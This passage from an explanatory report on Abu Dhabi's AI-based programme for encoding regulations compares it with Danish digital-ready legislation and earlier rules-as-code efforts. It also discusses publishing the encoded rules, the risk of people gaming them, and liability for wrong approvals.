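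Denmark focused on making its laws easier to automate. In January 2018 its parliamentary parties agreed on principles for "digital-ready legislation", including simple rules, consistent terms, reuse of public data and scope for automated processing. Since July 2018, ministries have had to assess how a new bill would work in practice, and a unit in the government's digital agency reviews drafts. Denmark does not generally publish its laws as code.

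This approach lasted, probably because it added a step to a process that ministries already followed. It also influenced the European Union, which now promotes digital-ready policymaking under its Interoperable Europe Act of 2024. A Danish reviewer who saw the exception for a "good reason" in the invented food regulation might ask the ministry to consider a fixed list of reasons. The list would still narrow the rule, but legislators would choose that openly instead of leaving it to an encoder.

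Danish critics have worried about this loss of discretion. The principles allow professional judgement where a law needs it, but ministries that want cheaper administration have an incentive to prefer rules that a computer can apply.

### The "world's first" claim

The main parts of MRG have clear precedents, so WAM's claim that it is the world's first "AI-native" initiative of its kind is much weaker than it sounds.

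| Part of MRG | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Software checks applications against official rules | Singapore's e-PlanCheck, early 2000s |
| A government turns a regulation into executable code | New South Wales, 2020 |
| Officials test rule changes in software | Tax models, for decades |
| A government plans to use AI across its body of law | The UAE's federal ecosystem, 2025 |

MRG may still be the first announced programme that is meant to cover a whole government, uses a leading company's language models to apply encoded rules, links findings to clauses and already handles live applications. Even this is hard to confirm, because other governments could be running something similar without publicity. Without an agreed test for "AI-native", the claim is almost impossible to disprove and not very informative.

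### Access for businesses and the public

The launch texts contain no commitment to publish the encoded rules. Businesses would probably gain more from access to these rules than from a slightly faster review. An importer could check a shipment against them before buying it, and an architect could try ten layouts in an afternoon. Competing software firms could also build the rules into their products, as they already do with tax tables.

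Abu Dhabi could provide access in several ways. It could publish the code, as New South Wales did with its gaming rules. It could keep the code private but offer a service that answers test cases, perhaps through TAMM. Or it could publish a plain-language list of its interpretations, such as what counts as "arrival". A test service is the most convenient for a small importer, but only published code or interpretations would let a lawyer see the reasons for an answer.

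The objection that people would game the rules is mostly unconvincing for ordinary requirements. An owner who measures carefully and builds a villa exactly 1.5 m from the boundary has done nothing wrong. The objection is much stronger for rules that decide which shipments inspectors open. The government has good reason to keep those secret, because a smuggler who could query them would soon learn what to avoid.

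Liability is a harder problem. If the public version wrongly approves a shipment of cheese and ADAFSA then refuses it, the importer will want to know who covers the loss. A government could label the tool as guidance only, but businesses would then hesitate to rely on it. It might be better to exempt importers from penalties for following the tool's result if they entered true facts and kept a copy of it, while still allowing ADAFSA to stop unsafe food.

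Openness also lets outsiders examine the code. Researchers reverse-engineered France's income tax calculation from source code that the tax authority published in 2016. Abu Dhabi has already moved a little in this direction, with a chatbot that helps architects find building rules and a 2025 promise of "instant guidance" for businesses. Publishing the encoded rules for a single product, such as chilled cheese, would cost little and show whether importers use them and what mistakes they find.
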